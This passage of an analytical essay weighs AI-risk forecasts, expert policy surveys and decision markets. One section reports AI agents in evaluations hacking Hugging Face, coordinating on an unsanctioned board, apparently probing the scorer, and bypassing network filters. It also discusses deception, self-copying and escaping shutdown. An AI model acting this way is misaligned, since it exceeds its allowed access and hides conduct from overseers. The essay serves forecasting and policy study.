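| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts did better on all four. All four results depend on how fast language models improved, so they are closer to one surprise than four, and they support the experts' higher estimates of extinction risk less than they might seem to. The forecasters made the opposite mistake about climate technology, expecting cheaper green hydrogen and far more capture of carbon dioxide from the air than the world had achieved by 2024.

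Across all 38 questions, accuracy had almost no correlation with people's estimates of long-term risks, and none of the small correlations was statistically significant. An official therefore can't use this record to choose between the experts' 3% estimate of the risk of extinction from AI and the superforecasters' 0.38%. The questions also weren't a very demanding test of skill. Individual forecasters were no more accurate than a simple rule that nothing would change, or another that current trends would continue, partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events or things that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than the typical individual.

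The tournament also can't show whether participants should have become more worried after the Olympiad result, because the organisers had not asked how such a result would change their extinction estimates. The two groups disagreed mainly about the consequences of technology, so a superforecaster could admit to being badly wrong about AI's progress in mathematics and still see little reason to change a forecast of extinction.

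Forecasters have continued to underestimate AI test scores. In late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regularly surveyed group of AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters, about a set of hard programming problems called LiveCodeBench Pro. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert forecast a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on a recent set of the problems. A reader pointed out below the post that the set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five, and that earlier models had solved three between them. The improvement in ability was probably smaller than the percentages suggest, but the experts' forecast for 2030 was still far too low.

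### Where the indicator events stand

Several leading indicator questions could resolve "yes" well before their deadlines, and events in 2026 have come close to what some of them describe. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In its August *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, OpenAI said it had traced the attack to a swarm of its own agents and moved to contain them. METR's August report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, describes about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board. About 700 of them joined the attack, which METR thought was mainly an attempt to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked.

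#### Power-seeking and shutdown

This question resolves "yes" if, by 2050, developers try to disable or destroy an AI system of their own that cost at least $5 million, after it does any of seven things. These include hacking, acquiring a large amount of computing power, taking control of a bank account, and getting around attempts to restrict what the system does. The system's reasons don't matter, so an attack meant to expose a scoring method could count.

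The developers' response is less certain to count as disabling a system. OpenAI contained its agents, but agents are running copies of a model, and stopping them leaves the model intact. A September incident may be a closer match. The Press Trust of India reported, in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, that an agent in a training run had bypassed a network filter to question an outside chatbot, and that OpenAI had stopped the run. Whoever resolves the question would have to decide whether stopping a run that could later restart is enough.

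In 2023 the superforecasters gave this event a 38% chance on average and the experts 54%. Public forecasts were higher. Metaculus' *Before 2050, will an AI system be shut down* stood at 70% in October 2024, with only 12 forecasters, and Manifold's version stood at 66% in May 2025. All of these forecasts predate the attack. The superforecasters also said that a "yes" would multiply their extinction estimate by 2.4 on average. Forecasters who had pictured a struggle to switch off a rogue AI may change their estimates less if an engineer simply ends a training run, even if both events satisfy the same criteria.

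#### Deception

The deception question can resolve "yes" by 2030 in three ways. In the first, a system from one of the top three AI laboratories does something its designers did not intend, and an inquiry by the company, a government or an independent regulator finds that it deceived or may have deceived its developers, with passive concealment counting as deception. In the second, an unintended action causes at least $10,000 of damage and a panel of experts concludes that the system hid its plan. In the third, a top laboratory publicly reports that one of its most advanced systems behaved deceptively.

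The agents' unsanctioned message board may count as passive concealment. But METR is not a regulator, so under the first route the finding would have to come from OpenAI or an official inquiry, and breaking a rule does not always involve hiding the breach. The third route is the easiest to meet because it requires only an admission, without any damage or a panel. The experts had put the chance of the question resolving "yes" at 66%, and the superforecasters had put it at 32%.

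#### Autonomous purchasing

The expert who suggested this question was thinking of AI that buys more than $1 million of goods or services a year. FRI's version sets a much higher threshold. By 2030, an executive at a large goods, retail or wholesale company must say that AI handles at least 40% of its purchasing without human involvement, or a survey must find an average of 10% across the S&P 500. The threshold is also met if AI products built for complex, novel purchases earn $10 billion or attract a million users.

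In 2023 the experts gave the purchasing question a 54% chance of a "yes" and the superforecasters gave it 35%. General figures on AI agents are too broad to answer it. McKinsey found, in *The state of AI in 2026*, that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of agents, up from 27% a year earlier, but this would include a firm whose agents only answer customers' emails.

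#### Self-copying and escape

The best crux from the adversarial collaboration was whether METR or a similar group would find that leading models can copy themselves and evade shutdown. The Hugging Face attack showed that agents could escape an isolated environment and work together, but it did not by itself show that they could keep running elsewhere while people tried to switch them off.

Anthropic disclosed similar breaches in July. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, a malicious software package from its Mythos 5 model ran on 15 systems. Running a small program on other people's machines is much easier than moving a whole model there. The median sceptic had thought a "yes" from the evaluators very unlikely, so that result would test whether sceptics change their estimates as they said they would.

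### The 2026 panel

LEAP asked about catastrophe in its ninth wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, a month before the attack on Hugging Face. It defined catastrophe as the 2022 tournament did. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives experts' estimates under two scenarios for AI progress by 2030: a slow one, in which AI is a capable assistant to human workers, and a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

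| Median expert's probability of catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

FRI describes the difference as roughly fivefold, which is right for 2050 and 2100, but for 2030 it is more than twelvefold. Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress would leave society less time to adapt, but some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective laws before anything killed a tenth of humanity. An incident like the July attack could give those panelists a reason to lower their estimates.

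Experts gave a 62% chance and superforecasters a 70% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage by 2050. Superforecasters were more pessimistic than experts about these smaller disasters.

Both groups also gave even odds that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. FRI decided that this did not count, because Anthropic had already released the models. A forecaster who had said she would change her estimate after a "yes" might still reasonably have changed it because of the suspension.

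The ninth wave does not show whether the panel has become more worried, because FRI does not compare these forecasts with earlier ones from LEAP. The nearest comparison is with the AI experts in the 2022 tournament, whose median for an AI catastrophe of the same size by 2100 was 12%. A single estimate from the LEAP experts covering all scenarios would presumably have fallen between 2% and 10%, but the two studies asked different people, so the difference is poor evidence that anyone changed their mind. A later wave that put the same questions to the same experts would give a first indication of whether the events since June have changed their estimates.

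## Asking panels to rate policies

An official who knows which warning signs to watch for still has to decide what to do about them. The cheapest way to get expert advice is to have a panel score each policy in a list. Panel members usually choose from a few ordered answers, such as "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and the organisers rank the policies by average score.

Panels may score agreement, effectiveness, feasibility or desirability, and a policy can do well on one of these and badly on another. For example, a treaty might ban training AI models above a certain size and put inspectors in every large data centre. An expert might rate it high on effectiveness, because nobody who complied would build the models she fears most, but low on feasibility, because she doesn't expect the great powers to let the inspectors in. She might give it a middling score on desirability, which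 includes side effects, if she thinks it would also delay new medicines. If the survey only asks whether she agrees that governments should sign the treaty, she has to weigh all of this herself, and a colleague who gives the same answer may have ignored feasibility.

Panelists can interpret even "effectiveness" in two ways. The treaty might work very well if every country obeyed it and hardly at all if one large country cheated. Unless the survey specifies which case to assume, the average rating will mix answers about both.

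### Agreement with nearly everything

*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) asked 92 specialists what companies trying to build AGI should do. Fifty-one replied, 25 from such companies and most of the others from universities, think tanks and nonprofits. Each scored up to 50 statements from −2 ("strongly disagree") to 2 ("strongly agree").

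The respondents agreed with almost everything. The average score was 1.39, and only 4.5% of the 2,285 ratings expressed any disagreement. Only 16% disagreed with the most disputed statement, that companies should not release models much more capable than any existing ones. All but one respondent supported each of seven practices, including risk assessments before release, third-party audits, tests for dangerous capabilities, and red teaming, in which outsiders attack a model to find its weaknesses. A government with enough staff to enforce only three of these seven would learn very little from the survey about which to choose.

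The wording explains some of this agreement, as Schuett and colleagues also suspect. The statement that companies should place "appropriate safety restrictions" on powerful models after release scored 1.8, but hardly anyone would oppose restrictions described as appropriate. Statements about particular ways to restrict a model scored lower: 1.3 for releasing it in stages and 1.2 for considering access only through an interface that the company controls. Schuett and colleagues attribute the lower scores to these statements also being too general, since the right way to release a model depends on the circumstances. It seems at least as likely that people object more when they can see what a policy involves.

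Vague wording can also hide disagreement. Suppose two experts strongly agree that companies should commission third-party audits, but one imagines a consultancy reading the company's documents for a week, while the other imagines a government team with full access to the model and the power to block its release. Each might oppose the other's version, but the survey would record the same answer from both. The statements also didn't specify when companies should act, so some respondents may have been thinking of the next year and others of the period just before AGI.

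Schuett and colleagues call the high agreement "a feature, not a bug", because a broadly accepted list gives standard-setters somewhere to start. This argument has some merit. The respondents also supported a chief risk officer, a risk committee on the board and an internal audit team, and as far as Schuett and colleagues could tell from public information, none of the leading companies had any of these at the time. A score of 1.4 makes the lack of a risk committee harder to defend, although it doesn't measure how much one would achieve.

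### Who is on the panel

The average also depends on who answers. The table shows how the three main groups scored some of the practices that divided them most.

| Practice | All | Company staff | Academia | Civil society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Let researchers from rival companies examine a model before release | 0.7 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Notify a government body before release | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
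| Notify people whom the model will harm | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| Notify rival companies before release | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| Average of all 50 practices | 1.39 | 1.54 | 1.16 | 1.36 |

Company staff were the most enthusiastic overall, by a statistically significant margin over each of the other groups. Schuett and colleagues take this to mean that people closer to the technology endorse the practices more strongly. But they had drawn some of the 50 statements from what the companies already did or planned to do, so the staff may partly have been approving of their own employers. Staff were less keen than the others on telling a government before a release, and on pausing development when a model shows dangerous capabilities (1.4, against 1.9 for everyone else). None of the differences on single practices was statistically significant in this small sample, but a panel with more academics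 could easily have ranked the practices differently.

People may also prefer the measures they know. Enterprise risk management, which companies in many industries use to track their risks, scored only 1.0, and a quarter of the respondents answered "I don't know". A similarly worded statement about information security standards scored 1.5. Schuett and colleagues think many respondents had not heard of the risk management frameworks the survey gave as examples. They had recruited people with a record in AGI safety and governance, and they suggest that later surveys include specialists from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. A safety engineer might well have rated risk management near the top and doubted tests for dangerous capabilities, which were then very new.

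### RAND's more doubtful panel

In a larger survey in 2024, 76 specialists assessed how effective 27 measures would be against four systemic risks from general-purpose AI, instead of saying whether they agreed with the measures. They judged a wide range of them to be both effective and technically feasible. A measure is technically feasible if engineers could carry it out, even if no legislature would require it.

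Experts are less positive about policies when they have to consider politics. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) examines which measures would give people an incentive to make an AI catastrophe less likely, such as one caused by a cyberattack, a biological weapon or the loss of human control. It reports on an online Delphi study conducted for the RAND Corporation in January and February 2025. Over three rounds, 24 US-based experts in AI technology and policy evaluated 11 categories of legal and policy measures, including how desirable and feasible each was.

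The panel was uncertain about most of the categories on both counts. It found voluntary safety standards and incentives to find and disclose risks the most promising. The least promising were mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions on particular actors. The experts also thought the federal government was unlikely to adopt comprehensive measures within five to ten years. Romanosky and colleagues therefore advise decision-makers to concentrate on what states, companies and nonprofits can do without the federal government. They mention well-designed disclosure programmes and legal safe harbours, which protect researchers from being sued for looking for dangerous flaws in AI systems.

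Audits were among the most popular measures with Schuett and colleagues' panel in 2023 and among the least promising to RAND's panel in 2025. The two panels may not have disagreed, because Schuett and colleagues asked whether companies should commission audits, while RAND's panel considered whether a government should compel them to. An expert could consistently support audits but oppose compelling them, for instance because she expects a legal requirement to turn audits into paperwork. An official who read only that "experts support audits" would not know whether the experts also supported a legal requirement.

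Voluntary standards are feasible partly because they require so little of companies. The companies most likely to adopt them already meet most of the requirements, while a reckless developer can decline to adopt them. RAND's panel may have taken this into account when it judged desirability, but the high ranking of voluntary standards is no evidence that they would reduce the risk by much.

#### Falling confidence

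By the end of the third round, the experts had become more sceptical about the feasibility of most categories. The most obvious explanation is that Donald Trump returned to the presidency on 20 January 2025, in the middle of the study, and revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI the same day. Anyone rating the chances of federal regulation had good reason to rate them lower in February than in early January.

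The Delphi format may also have contributed. Panelists can easily list obstacles to a law, such as lobbying, lawsuits or a shortage of qualified inspectors, and someone who had thought of only one obstacle might lower her rating after reading the other panelists' answers. The later ratings would then be better informed. But they could also be lower just because people moved towards a pessimistic majority.

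If the news was the main cause, feasibility ratings go out of date quickly. RAND published these in March 2026, more than a year after collecting them. The ratings can also be self-fulfilling. If officials stop working on mandatory audits because a panel called them infeasible, nobody will have drafted a bill when an accident makes Congress willing to pass one. If a senator is deciding whether to spend a year on that bill, its feasibility depends partly on what she decides.

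### Rating risks with and without "pragmatic" measures

The largest recent panel rated risks instead of individual policies. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri et al., 2026) reports a three-round Delphi study from late 2025, in which 272 experts considered 24 AI risks. The results are still relevant to policy because the experts judged how severe the harm would be under two scenarios. According to the definitions MIT FutureTech published with the results, organisations and governments add no new AI-specific safeguards under "business as usual", and make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to address the risks under "pragmatic mitigations".

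The experts thought 18 of the 24 risks were more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe without new safeguards, according to the MIT Sloan School of Management. With pragmatic mitigations, five risks remained above 10%. The estimates covered the next five years, according to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses or something comparable, so a very costly cyberattack that killed nobody would count. These figures therefore can't be compared with forecasts about the death of a tenth of humanity.

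The drop from 18 risks to five suggests that these experts believe ordinary measures would help a good deal. A minister can't learn from it which measures would help, because the scenario names none. One expert may have pictured better testing inside companies and another a licensing law with heavy fines. The definition also assumes that the efforts are cost-effective, which the minister would want the panel to judge. Counting the risks above a threshold is a crude way to measure improvement, because a risk that falls from 60% to 15% stays on the list while one that falls from 11% to 9% leaves it.

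### Similar forecasts, different preferences

Differences in policy ratings don't always come from different expectations. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked the same people for economic forecasts and for their opinions of six policies. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 52 specialists from AI companies and AI policy organisations, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public.

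The table gives the median forecasts for the United States. Labour force participation is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, and was about 62% when the survey ended. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses humans at most mental and physical tasks by 2030.

| Group | Annual growth, 2045–2049 | Participation in 2050 | Growth if AI progress is rapid | Participation if AI progress is rapid |
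|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 58.3% | 3.5% | 55.0% |
| AI specialists | 3.0% | 60% | 5.3% | 54% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 58.2% | 4.0% | 54.6% |
| Public | 2.8% | 60% | 4.5% | 57.7% |

The four groups expected much the same economy unless AI progress was rapid, and even then they disagreed more within each group than between groups. They differed much more on policy. Among economists, 71.8% supported retraining for workers affected by AI, but only 37.4% supported a universal basic income, which pays everyone a regular sum whether or not they work, and 13.7% supported a job guarantee, under which the government offers work to anyone who wants it. The main division was between experts and the public. According to Karger and colleagues, the experts strongly favoured targeted measures such as retraining, while the public supported both those and the broader programmes.

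Members of the public expected more people to remain in the labour force than the economists did, with or without rapid progress, so a gloomier forecast about jobs can't explain the public's support for a job guarantee, at least at the median. The public may have had different beliefs about what a job guarantee would cost and whether it would work. They may also care more about security than about total output, or may have been thinking about their own jobs, which are less secure than those of tenured economists. Karger and colleagues also asked for numerical estimates of each policy's effect on growth and participation, which can help separate beliefs about a policy from the value people place on its results.

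Economists know more than most people about how a job guarantee would affect output, but their training gives them no special authority on how much output a country should give up so that nobody is out of work. A single score for support combines the two judgments, so a minister who adopts the panel's ranking also adopts its values. In AI safety, too, experts who agree about the danger can disagree about how much innovation or privacy to sacrifice to reduce it.

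The percentages come from a small, self-selected group. Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts, and about 3% completed the survey, which took eight hours on average. The economists who completed it were younger and more often European than those invited. Weighting the answers to correct for these differences made little difference to the main results, but weighting can't correct for whatever made these economists more willing than others to spend that long on a survey about AI.

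### Scores and costs

Ratings on these scales can't be weighed against a policy's price because the answers have an order but no units. "Strongly agree" is more than "somewhat agree", but the scale doesn't define how much more. The averages therefore depend on the numbers that researchers assign to the answers. Suppose half a panel strongly agrees with one policy and the other half is neutral, while everyone somewhat agrees with a second policy. With the usual values of 2 for "strongly agree", 1 for "somewhat agree" and 0 for neutral, both policies average 1. If "strongly agree" counts as 3, the first policy averages 1.5 and ranks higher, but if it counts as 1.5, the first policy averages 0.75 and ranks lower. All three sets of values keep the answers in the same order, so the responses can't show which ranking is right.

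Even if effectiveness scores were perfectly reliable, an official couldn't use them to compare value for money. For example, a disclosure rule might cost $10 million and lower the risk of a disaster from 10% to 9.9%, while a security programme might cost $1 billion and lower it to 8%. A panel might reasonably give the rule 3 out of 5 and the programme 4. The programme prevents 20 times as much risk, but the rule prevents five times as much per dollar. The official can't work out either figure from the scores. She needs both, because the rule can be adopted only once and spending more on it wouldn't match the programme's total reduction in risk.

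Economists have such figures for some policies. Karger and colleagues cite a study by Hyman, Kovak and Leive of Trade Adjustment Assistance, an American programme for workers who lose their jobs to foreign competition. The study found that this kind of support shortened unemployment by 1.26 quarters on average, raised workers' total earnings by more than $18,000, and paid for itself. Nobody can run a comparable study of measures against an AI catastrophe, because none has happened, and this is one reason researchers use ratings instead.

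Panels also score policies one at a time, although governments adopt them in combinations. Tests for dangerous capabilities and third-party audits both scored near the top in 2023, but a thorough audit would probably include such tests. A country that already had one might gain little from adding the other. A policy can also depend on another to work. For example, a duty to report accidents may achieve nothing until an agency has the power to act on the reports.

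### The case for ratings

Ratings are quick, though, and can cover many options. Respondents in the 2023 survey took a median of 11 minutes to rate up to 50 practices, or about 15 seconds each. Rating 50 practices would take each person almost 17 hours at the pace of the main survey in the conditional trees study. Respondents can also suggest ideas that the organisers missed. When Schuett and colleagues asked what their list lacked, respondents suggested another 50 practices, including protection for whistleblowers and public forecasts of how often AI would cause harmful incidents.

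Such a survey would naturally be used to shorten a long list of policies before anyone makes careful estimates. This may work less well than expected, as FRI found when it screened its 2030 questions with one-minute ratings. Policies may be easier to judge quickly, since experts have often argued about them for years. Researchers could check whether the screening works by also studying in depth a few low-rated policies chosen at random, as FRI did with its questions.

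The best reason to keep asking for ratings is that they can take feasibility into account. An estimate of how much a policy would reduce risk normally assumes that the government has adopted it, so it leaves out the chance of adoption. Suppose the treaty with inspectors would cut a 10% risk to 5% but has a 1% chance of adoption. Proposing it would lower the risk by 0.05 percentage points on average. A disclosure programme that would cut the risk only to 9.5%, but has a 50% chance of adoption, would lower it by 0.25 points. RAND's panel put incentives for disclosure near the top and strict regulation near the bottom. Differences in feasibility could justify that order even if strict regulation would do far more good once in force.

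However, the order depends on what probability "infeasible" stands for. If the treaty's chance of adoption were 10%, proposing it would lower the risk by 0.5 points, twice as much as the disclosure programme. An expert could choose the lowest feasibility rating in either case. It would be better to ask for the probability that a named government will adopt a specific measure by a certain date. Answering would still take only a minute or two, and within a few years anyone could check the panel's accuracy.

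## Why a forecast conditional on a policy is not the policy's effect

After estimating the chance that a government will adopt a policy, a panel can also estimate how likely a catastrophe is if the government adopts it and how likely one is if it doesn't. The difference between these two estimates usually doesn't measure the policy's effect, because futures in which the government adopts the policy also differ in other ways from futures in which it doesn't.

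A conditional forecast, P(U|policy), estimates the risk in futures where the government happens to adopt the policy. An official deciding whether to support the policy needs to know the risk if somebody imposed it regardless of other circumstances, which statisticians write P(U|do(policy)). The policy's effect is that risk minus the risk if somebody blocked the policy in the same way.

The blogger Dynomight gives a medical example in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*. People with high vitamin D levels are about 56% as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels, but they are also richer, thinner and less likely to smoke. Randomised trials suggest that taking vitamin D lowers the risk of death only a little, if at all.

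Governments that adopt a policy also differ from those that don't. They tend to act after something alarming has happened, so adoption can be a sign of danger. It can also be a sign of safety, because competent governments may pass more safety laws and do many other useful things.

### A law that halves the risk and appears to double it

Suppose there is a 20% chance of a serious AI incident in the next few years. The government has a 60% chance of passing a licensing law if the incident happens and a 5% chance if it doesn't. Without the law, the risk of catastrophe is 10% after an incident and 1% without one. The law halves both risks.

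| Future | Probability | Risk of catastrophe | Contribution to total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident, law | 12% | 5% | 0.60% |
| Incident, no law | 8% | 10% | 0.80% |
| No incident, law | 4% | 0.5% | 0.02% |
| No incident, no law | 76% | 1% | 0.76% |

The government passes the law in 16% of futures, which contribute 0.62 percentage points of the total risk, so the risk given adoption is 0.62 divided by 16, or 3.9%. The other 84% of futures contribute 1.56 points, so the risk given no adoption is 1.9%. Someone who compared these two figures might conclude that the law doubles the risk.

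If somebody imposed the law in every future, the risk would be 20% × 5% + 80% × 0.5%, or 1.4%. If somebody blocked it in every future, the risk would be 20% × 10% + 80% × 1%, or 2.8%, so the law cuts the risk by 1.4 percentage points. The conditional forecast is still higher with the law than without it, because an incident has happened in three quarters of the futures with the law but in fewer than one in ten of those without it.

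The forecasters would be right to worry if the law passed, since that would probably mean there had been an incident. Whether the law passes would also be a reasonably good indicator question, with about 1% of maximum VOI, since an indicator event doesn't have to cause the outcome.

A government's competence can produce the opposite error. Suppose that in half of futures a capable government adopts a useless reporting rule 80% of the time and manages AI well in other ways, so the risk is 1%. In the other half, a weak government adopts the rule 20% of the time and the risk is 3%. The risk is then 1.4% given adoption and 2.6% otherwise, so a rule that does nothing seems to cut the risk by almost half. Because the error can go either way, an official can't correct for it by adjusting every conditional forecast in the same direction.

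*Prediction market does not imply causation* (Dynomight, 2022) describes a play-money market on whether anyone would launch a nuclear weapon in combat that year. Its prices implied an 18% chance if NATO declared a no-fly zone in Ukraine and 5.4% if it didn't. Dynomight thinks the gap probably reflected the danger that NATO and Russian planes would clash. But a declaration would also have revealed that NATO's leaders were more aggressive than people had thought, and so more likely to do other dangerous things, such as sending tanks. We can't tell from the two prices how much of the gap each explanation accounts for.

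### Choosing policies by betting

The economist Robin Hanson has proposed that governments make decisions using this kind of comparison. In *My Best Idea*, Hanson (2026) dates the idea, which he calls decision markets, to a post of 25 April 1996. *Futarchy*, his short statement of the proposal, is named after his term for government by such markets. Voters or officials first choose a measure of success, such as national welfare. Traders then bet on that measure in two markets, one for the case where the government adopts a proposal and one for the case where it doesn't. The organisers refund all bets in the market whose condition turns out false. The government adopts the proposal if traders expect more welfare with it than without it.

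The proposal went a long time without serious trials. In *Futarchy Details*, Hanson mentions two that were each about a year old when he wrote. One was at MetaDAO, an online organisation that uses the markets for important governance decisions, and the other was at a foreign government's health organisation that he did not have permission to name.

If traders priced the licensing law perfectly while the government went on deciding as before, the market prices would make the law look like a bad idea. A 2015 post by Anders_H, *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, raised this objection with an example about a presidential election. Dynomight has since argued the same point with an example about Tesla's board. Suppose traders think Elon Musk is a slightly poor chief executive, but have heard a rumour that the chair of the board hates him and wants to ruin him. If she fires him, the rumour is probably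 true, and she may go on to damage the company. The share price conditional on his dismissal is therefore lower, even though the dismissal by itself would raise it. Asking about a dismissal next week and a share price in six months doesn't help much. It ensures that the later price didn't cause the dismissal, but the chair's hostility could still have caused both.

#### When the market decides

Dynomight uses an example with two coins to answer the proposal that the board commit to following the market, so that its private motives no longer matter. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. The organisers will flip whichever coin has the higher price when trading ends, pay $1 per contract if it lands heads, and refund bets on the other coin.

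Coin A is the better choice, but a trader should pay more for B if she expects someone to discover before trading ends whether B always lands heads or always lands tails. If it's heads, B's price will rise, the organisers will flip it and she will collect $1. If it's tails, B's price will fall and she will get her money back, so she can't lose money at any price below $1.

Bolton Bailey ran this as a real market and revealed the nature of coin B 24 hours before it closed. Before the announcement, traders bid B far above A, as Dynomight had predicted.

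Hanson, in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, accepts the result but concludes more narrowly that the bias arises when traders set a price before new information arrives and someone then uses that information to decide. In Bailey's market, the prices were correct by the close, when no more information was coming. Dynomight also described a version in which the market might end on any day without warning, so the bias lasts until the end. Hanson would address this by holding a separate market just before each possible decision, in which the options are to flip A, flip B, or wait.

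Hanson's *Decision Selection Bias* states that conditional and causal estimates differ only when the decision depends on information that market prices don't reflect. He therefore wants insiders to trade, and the market to make the decision at a clearly announced time. He gives an example in which the bias leads a board to keep a chief executive it should dismiss, but he considers such cases rare.

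Hanson's reply is fairly convincing for a board that will vote this afternoon, but it helps much less with the questions AI forecasters usually face. If forecasters in 2026 estimate the risk given that the United States licenses AI developers by 2030, Congress will have four years of news that they haven't seen. The forecast comes first, then the news, then the decision, which is the order Hanson warns against.

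#### The bronze bull

*Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern*, a later essay, claims that the bias persists even when the market decides which policies to adopt. Suppose someone proposes to spend half a billion dollars on a giant bronze bull in Times Square as a monument to prosperity, which would make the country slightly poorer. If traders believe that a market would approve the bull only when the economy was strong, they will expect more welfare in the futures with the bull, bid accordingly, and so cause its approval. The belief is self-fulfilling, and a trader who ignores it and bets on the bull's actual effect will lose money. Conversely, traders might reject a useful rescue package because approving it would suggest that a crisis was coming.

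The mechanism is possible, but it requires traders to learn something new from approval. A trader who can watch the prices up to the last minute has mostly seen what the others think, so approval adds little. The bias should therefore be weaker near the close of trading, as it was with the coins.

The essay's evidence from practice is thin, as it says. Ford once ran internal markets on whether customers would like car features, conditional on the company testing them. The low and middle prices were much too high, perhaps because traders assumed that Ford would test only promising features. But Ford may have refunded some of the bets that researchers counted as losses, which would make the traders look more optimistic than they were.

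### When honesty doesn't pay

Conditional forecasts can mislead even if every forecaster reports honestly. Decision markets may also reward dishonesty, as the computer scientists Othman and Sandholm showed in 2010. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a company that will invest in solar or wind energy, whichever has the higher market probability of making a profit. Those probabilities are two thirds for solar and two fifths for wind. The last trader agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only one third.

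The organisers pay traders for improving on the previous forecast, and only for the option the company chooses. If the last trader corrects only the solar forecast, the company invests in wind and she earns nothing, because she hasn't improved the wind forecast. If she also falsely claims that wind has no chance, the company invests in solar, the worse option. Her correction then earns her an expected 2/9 of a point under the quadratic rule, which ranks forecasts as the Brier score does.

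Chen and colleagues prove that a market can make an honest forecast every trader's single best report only if each option has some chance of being chosen. Two experts who disagree about how good an option is should give different forecasts for it. But if the company will never choose that option, no outcome will show which forecast is right, so no payment rule can reward the expert who made it.

If every option has some chance of being chosen, organisers can restore honest incentives by dividing the score for the chosen option by the probability of choosing it. If *r* is that probability and *S* is the ordinary score, each option contributes *r* × (*S*/*r*) = *S* to the expected score, as though the organisers had tried them all. Chen and colleagues compare this with a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam paper. Students will prepare for every question if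 he might mark any of them and gives proportionally more weight to those he is less likely to pick. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2021) extends the result to markets where people trade securities instead of submitting probabilities.

A government could give its preferred policy a 99% chance, but it would have to adopt an inferior one 1% of the time and multiply the forecasters' scores by 100 when it did. Chen and colleagues also offer a method without random choice, in which the decision-maker asks a single expert to recommend an action and ties the expert's pay to the result, for example through a share of the profits. This can produce good advice, but not an estimate of how much each option would achieve.

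Hanson doubts that the incentive to lie matters when many traders compete, because others can profit by correcting a false price. A small expert panel lacks this protection. Its members may also care which policy is chosen, a motive that Chen and colleagues leave out of their model.

### Ways to ask about the effect itself

#### Stipulating an outside intervention

The simplest remedy is to ask forecasters to suppose that on 1 January 2027 a lottery unconnected with AI forces Congress to pass a particular law, and then to suppose that the lottery forbids Congress from passing it. Since the draw doesn't depend on incidents or competence, forecasters can infer nothing else about the world from its result.

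Nobody can ever check the answers, though, and forecasters may still imagine the circumstances in which such laws normally pass. The question also has to specify the law's budget, penalties and duration, or forecasters will picture different laws.

In *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, Abaluck (2026) accepts that forecasts of what different regulations would do matter more for decisions than ordinary conditional forecasts, but he expects them to depend heavily on the details of each regulation. He would therefore use forecasts of the risk from continuing as planned to show that some action is needed, and choose the action by other methods.

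One of his sample questions is how likely an AI-assisted biological incident is to kill at least a million people within about a year if OpenAI releases a future model, GPT-7, without enhanced biosecurity safeguards. The incident counts only if it would not have happened without access to the model, or if that access contributed substantially. This excludes disasters in which the model was incidental, but it doesn't remove selection effects. OpenAI might leave out the safeguards because tests had shown that the model was little help to an attacker. The forecast risk could then be lower without safeguards than with them, even if safeguards always reduce the risk.

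#### Conditioning on the situation just before adoption

Forecasters can also give separate estimates for each situation in which the government might act. In the licensing example, they would give 5% with the law and 10% without it if there had been an incident, and 0.5% and 1% if there had not. Weighting these estimates by the 20% and 80% chances of the two situations gives the correct answers, 1.4% with the law and 2.8% without it.

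This works only if the list covers everything that affects both adoption and risk. Five yes-or-no factors produce 32 situations and require 64 forecasts. Dynomight, who considers the same method for a chief executive and a recession, dislikes it partly because the list must also leave out anything the decision would change. Suppose the licensing law, passed today, would halve the chance of an incident to 10%. The risk with the law would then be 10% × 5% + 90% × 0.5%, or 0.95%. Forecasters who kept the chance of an incident at 20% would still forecast 1.4% and miss about a quarter of the law's benefit. The list therefore has to describe the situation just before the government acts, with separate questions for a law passed before an incident and a law passed after one.

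#### Asking for mechanisms

Organisers can ask forecasters why their two conditional estimates differ. Someone who gives 3.9% and 1.9% might explain that the law would probably follow an incident, and that she expects it to make developers more careful. The organisers would then know to ask separately about its effect on developers.

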